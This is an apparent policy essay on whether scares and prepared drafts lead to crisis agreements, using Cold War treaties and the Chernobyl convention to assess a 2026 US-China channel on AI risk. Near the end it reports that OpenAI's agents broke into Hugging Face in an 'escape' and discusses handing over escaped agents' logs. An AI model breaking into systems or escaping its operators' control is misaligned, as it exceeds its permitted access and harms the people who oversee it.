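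During the International Geophysical Year of 1957 and 1958, twelve countries ran research stations on and around Antarctica, on the understanding that nothing they did would affect anyone's territorial claim. In May 1958 the United States invited the other eleven to negotiate a treaty. Their diplomats met privately in Washington about sixty times before the formal conference opened in October 1959, and all twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December.

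The Antarctic Treaty allows only peaceful activity and bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions. It freezes territorial claims without settling whether they are valid, so no government had to give up its claim to sign. Any of the original parties may inspect any station at any time. The parties must also give advance notice of expeditions and meet regularly to consult, which are two of the tasks of a crisis mechanism. These habits proved durable enough that in June 1982, the month the Falklands War ended, British and Argentine diplomats attended the same Antarctic meeting in Wellington.

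An agreement on space took longer. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States proposed reserving space for peaceful purposes, and in 1960 President Eisenhower suggested applying the principles of the Antarctic Treaty to it. The Soviet Union wanted to link the issue to American military bases abroad. In July 1962 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and the radiation damaged several satellites.

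The test ban of August 1963 outlawed such explosions. That October the UN General Assembly called on states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and in December it adopted a declaration of principles for space. When the United States and the Soviet Union submitted draft treaties in June 1966, they could take much of the wording from these resolutions. The General Assembly endorsed an agreed text six months later, and governments began signing it on 27 January 1967.

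The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit and from the Moon, and bars countries from claiming territory there. A state must also consult others before starting anything that might seriously interfere with other states' activities. The treaty does not ban missiles that pass through space, or conventional weapons in orbit. It also did not stop the Soviet Union from testing a system designed to send a warhead part of the way round the Earth. American officials decided this did not break the treaty, because the tests carried no warhead and did not complete an orbit.

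Both treaties required governments to give up things they did not much want. A bomb in orbit was harder to control and less accurate than a missile on the ground, and a base in Antarctica would have been expensive and far from any likely war. Neither superpower had a military lead to give up in either place. Frontier AI is already valuable to armies and companies, so limits on it look more like the Baruch Plan than like these treaties. A channel for reporting accidents has more in common with the Antarctic rules on notice and consultation, because governments give up little by taking part.

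### What can twelve agreements prove?

Six agreements within two years of a scare may sound like a strong pattern, but it depends on how often scares occur. If they happen at random, once every T years on average, the chance that an arbitrary date falls within two years of the last one is

$$1 - e^{-2/T}$$

If scares come every three years, an agreement has a 49 per cent chance of falling that close to one by luck alone, so about six of twelve would. If they come every ten years, the chance is 18 per cent, or about two of twelve. The table therefore cannot show that scares produce agreements unless we also count the scares that produced none.

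Many scares led to no new mechanism. In October 1961 American and Soviet tanks faced each other at close range in Berlin. According to Miller, the idea of a direct line between the leaders had already come up by 1958, but the standoff did not lead to one. In November 1979 a training tape made American computers show a large Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty chip caused more false alarms. Relations were collapsing over Afghanistan, and no new agreement on warnings followed for years. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The two countries had promised in 2005 to announce tests of ballistic missiles, but not of cruise missiles, and no known agreement has since included cruise missiles.

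These failures suggest that a scare helps mainly when governments are on good enough terms to act on it. The effects of the scare and of better relations are hard to separate, though, because the Cuban missile crisis frightened both leaders and also led to the thaw in which they agreed on the hotline.

Work on these mechanisms often began before the scare credited with producing them, and the scare moved an existing proposal forward. Both superpowers had included better communication between leaders in their disarmament proposals in 1962, before the missile crisis. The United States proposed talks on naval incidents in the spring of 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. The WHO's members ordered a revision of the old health regulations in 1995, eight years before most governments had heard of SARS.

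The table also mixes two kinds of agreement. The Antarctic and Outer Space treaties limit where states may put weapons. The other ten cover conduct, such as how governments warn, question and behave towards each other, and do not limit capabilities. It makes sense that the conduct agreements came later, because officers could not write sensible rules for shadowing ships until ships had begun to shadow each other. Limits on weapons, however, become harder to agree on once a state has them. On this reading, the absence of early hotlines is only weak evidence that early hotlines are impossible.

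The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis management channels but opposes enforceable limits, and warns that the naval limits of the 1920s and the ban on biological weapons also began as talks. That worry matters when designing a channel, because a government that suspects a warning line will lead to inspections may refuse the line too. But the Washington-Moscow hotline has not limited anyone's weapons in more than sixty years.

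### When a draft was ready

The nuclear-accident convention is the clearest case of earlier work saving time. After the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency worked out what governments should tell each other about an accident. The agency published their work as voluntary guidelines in January 1985, when too few governments would have accepted binding ones.

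Fifteen months later the reactor at Chernobyl exploded. Government experts met in Vienna on 21 July 1986 and finished the text of the convention on 15 August, along with a second one on emergency assistance. Four weeks is very fast for such a treaty. The experts could draw on the guidelines for what to report and to whom, and the Soviet Union wanted to look cooperative after embarrassing itself by keeping quiet for two days. It is hard to say how much each of these contributed to the speed.

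The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed on the hotline quickly once both wanted it. According to Miller's chronology, the United States submitted a working paper on 12 December 1962, the Soviet Union accepted the idea on 5 April 1963, and they signed the agreement on 20 June. The proposal was simple, and the two governments could discuss it in an existing disarmament committee in Geneva.

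By contrast, governments began negotiating the pandemic agreement that followed COVID-19 without an agreed text. The WHO's members adopted it only in May 2025, more than five years after the organization declared an emergency, and left the rules on sharing virus samples and vaccines to a later annex. The lack of a draft explains only part of the delay, because the subject involved money and patents and was much harder than notification. A draft is also not enough by itself, since the detailed American plans for international control of atomic energy in 1946 did not lead to an agreement.

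### Was Mythos the scare?

Both the timing and the accounts of people close to the talks suggest that Mythos prompted them. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and five weeks later Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls the announcement the turning point. Julian Gewirtz, who handled China policy in the Biden White House, told ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that the Trump administration's change of attitude appeared directly tied to it. Senior officials had mocked AI safety until then. American officials gave a similar account in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), which reports that alarm in both capitals prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel before the May summit.

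The evidence about Beijing is weaker. Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Chinese concern had been rising before Mythos. A policy framework published in 2025 covered misuse and loss of control at greater length than the 2024 version, and a new working group had begun writing technical safety standards. After Mythos, some Chinese officials seemed shaken, while others treated it as one more cyber problem. It seemed to Sheehan that Washington was the side pushing to discuss the subject.

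The idea of a channel was also older than Mythos, which probably mainly added urgency. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, believed that Xi and his foreign minister were already convinced of the need to cooperate when they met Biden at Woodside, California, in November 2023, though they felt less urgency than the Americans. But four people who attended the Geneva talks six months later recalled that the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as almost theoretical. In January 2026, three months before Mythos was announced, Sullivan called for the two countries to engage on AI's grave risks in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*.

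According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators believe instead that Washington sought talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China signed up 28 partner countries at a conference in Shanghai in July. But Trump had already agreed to the talks in May, so the conference can at most have made him keener.

A second scare may matter more to the channel itself. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a commentary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy cites that escape as a reason sustained communication has become more vital. The escape gave the governments a real example of an accident they might report to each other. Most likely, Mythos brought Washington back to talks and the escapes made an incident line look useful, but the governments have released no records that would confirm this.

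US-China relations must also be part of the explanation. ABC News reported that Trump was remarkably warm to Xi in September, a year after escalating the trade war, and that the two extended their trade truce by two months. If Mythos had appeared during the worst of the tariff fight in 2025, it might have been another scare that produced no mechanism.

### Did unofficial talks prepare the ground?

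By September 2026, specialists had been discussing AI with their foreign counterparts in unofficial dialogues for years. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue began in October 2019, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, cites a count of twelve such dialogues between China and the West. Ruhl argued for an AI hotline in June 2024, and Kelly and colleagues tested frameworks with Chinese counterparts in Shanghai and Beijing before the May summit.

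Edelman explains in Brookings' *From Geneva* that officials might need this help because they do not have time for a hundred hours of dialogue or a fifty-page study of every question. By the time leaders wanted an announcement, both sides already had proposals for a hotline, a standing dialogue and a list of shared risks.

But the same unofficial talks had been running for more than four years when officials met in Geneva in 2024. Ryan Hass, who has taken part in the talks with Edelman, calls the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and diplomatically unprepared, and says each side expected a different agenda. If unofficial preparation were enough, that meeting should have gone better. The September agreement also describes the channel so briefly that two governments could have written it without any such preparation.

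In Kimmel's small poll, people from the unofficial talks rated progress as more feasible than former negotiators did on nearly every topic, which is another reason for caution. The people from the unofficial talks may understand the technology better, or have grown used to partners who cannot commit a government to anything. Unofficial talks probably made the September agreement easier by giving officials tested ideas and people to call, but they do not seem to have caused it. They could matter more in the next stage, when somebody has to write the procedures.

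### Texts for the next shock

Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, argues that there will never be a good time for AI diplomacy between the two countries, but that 2026 is much better than 2024. The next opportunity may come after another accident and may be short. Suppose that political will halves every six months after a shock, and that the chance of agreement is proportional to the will that remains. Negotiators who start from nothing and need twelve months will finish with 25 per cent of it left. If a prepared text cuts the work to four months, they will finish with

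$$0.5^{4/6} \approx 0.63$$

or 63 per cent. These figures are invented, and the advantage shrinks if fear lasts. If will halves only every three years, the two figures are 79 and 93 per cent.

It is most worth preparing the demanding duties, such as handing over an escaped agent's logs. Neither government will accept these today, but both might after a bad accident. Officials or unofficial experts could draft them as short annexes in both languages, agree on the translation, and file them without asking anyone to sign.

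An agreement may not fit the next crisis. The 1985 guidelines were useful after Chernobyl because that reactor accident resembled the earlier one, but AI changes within months. Drafters would do better to specify what a government needs to know after any accident, such as whether the system is still running and who can stop it, than to describe particular models. They would also have to revise the annexes every few months, so an annual meeting would probably be too slow.

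A draft agreement will also help little if each side suspects the other of causing the accident. After the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, no draft agreement on warnings could have persuaded Jiang Zemin to take Clinton's call that week. For such cases, the most useful annex might be one that takes effect automatically and requires both sides to preserve their records for thirty days while they dispute who was responsible.

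Haste can produce weak agreements too. In September 2015, a few months after the United States disclosed the theft of millions of government personnel records, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would support the theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. Kimmel describes the promise as short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge its intent. Drafters without a deadline have time to notice such flaws. An annex that requires logs to be handed over within 48 hours is easier to check than one that forbids bad intentions.

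A more serious danger is that preparing for a shock becomes an excuse to wait for one. Ruhl warned in 2024 that the world could not afford to wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis, and the governments that learned from Cuba were lucky to survive it. Asia Society also argues that approval from leaders, without agencies able to evaluate models and follow through, yields "a channel rather than a process". Governments can sign a text within four weeks of a shock, but they cannot train a duty officer that quickly. It therefore makes most sense to draft the harder annexes while a working line is already in place, with help from the people who answer it.
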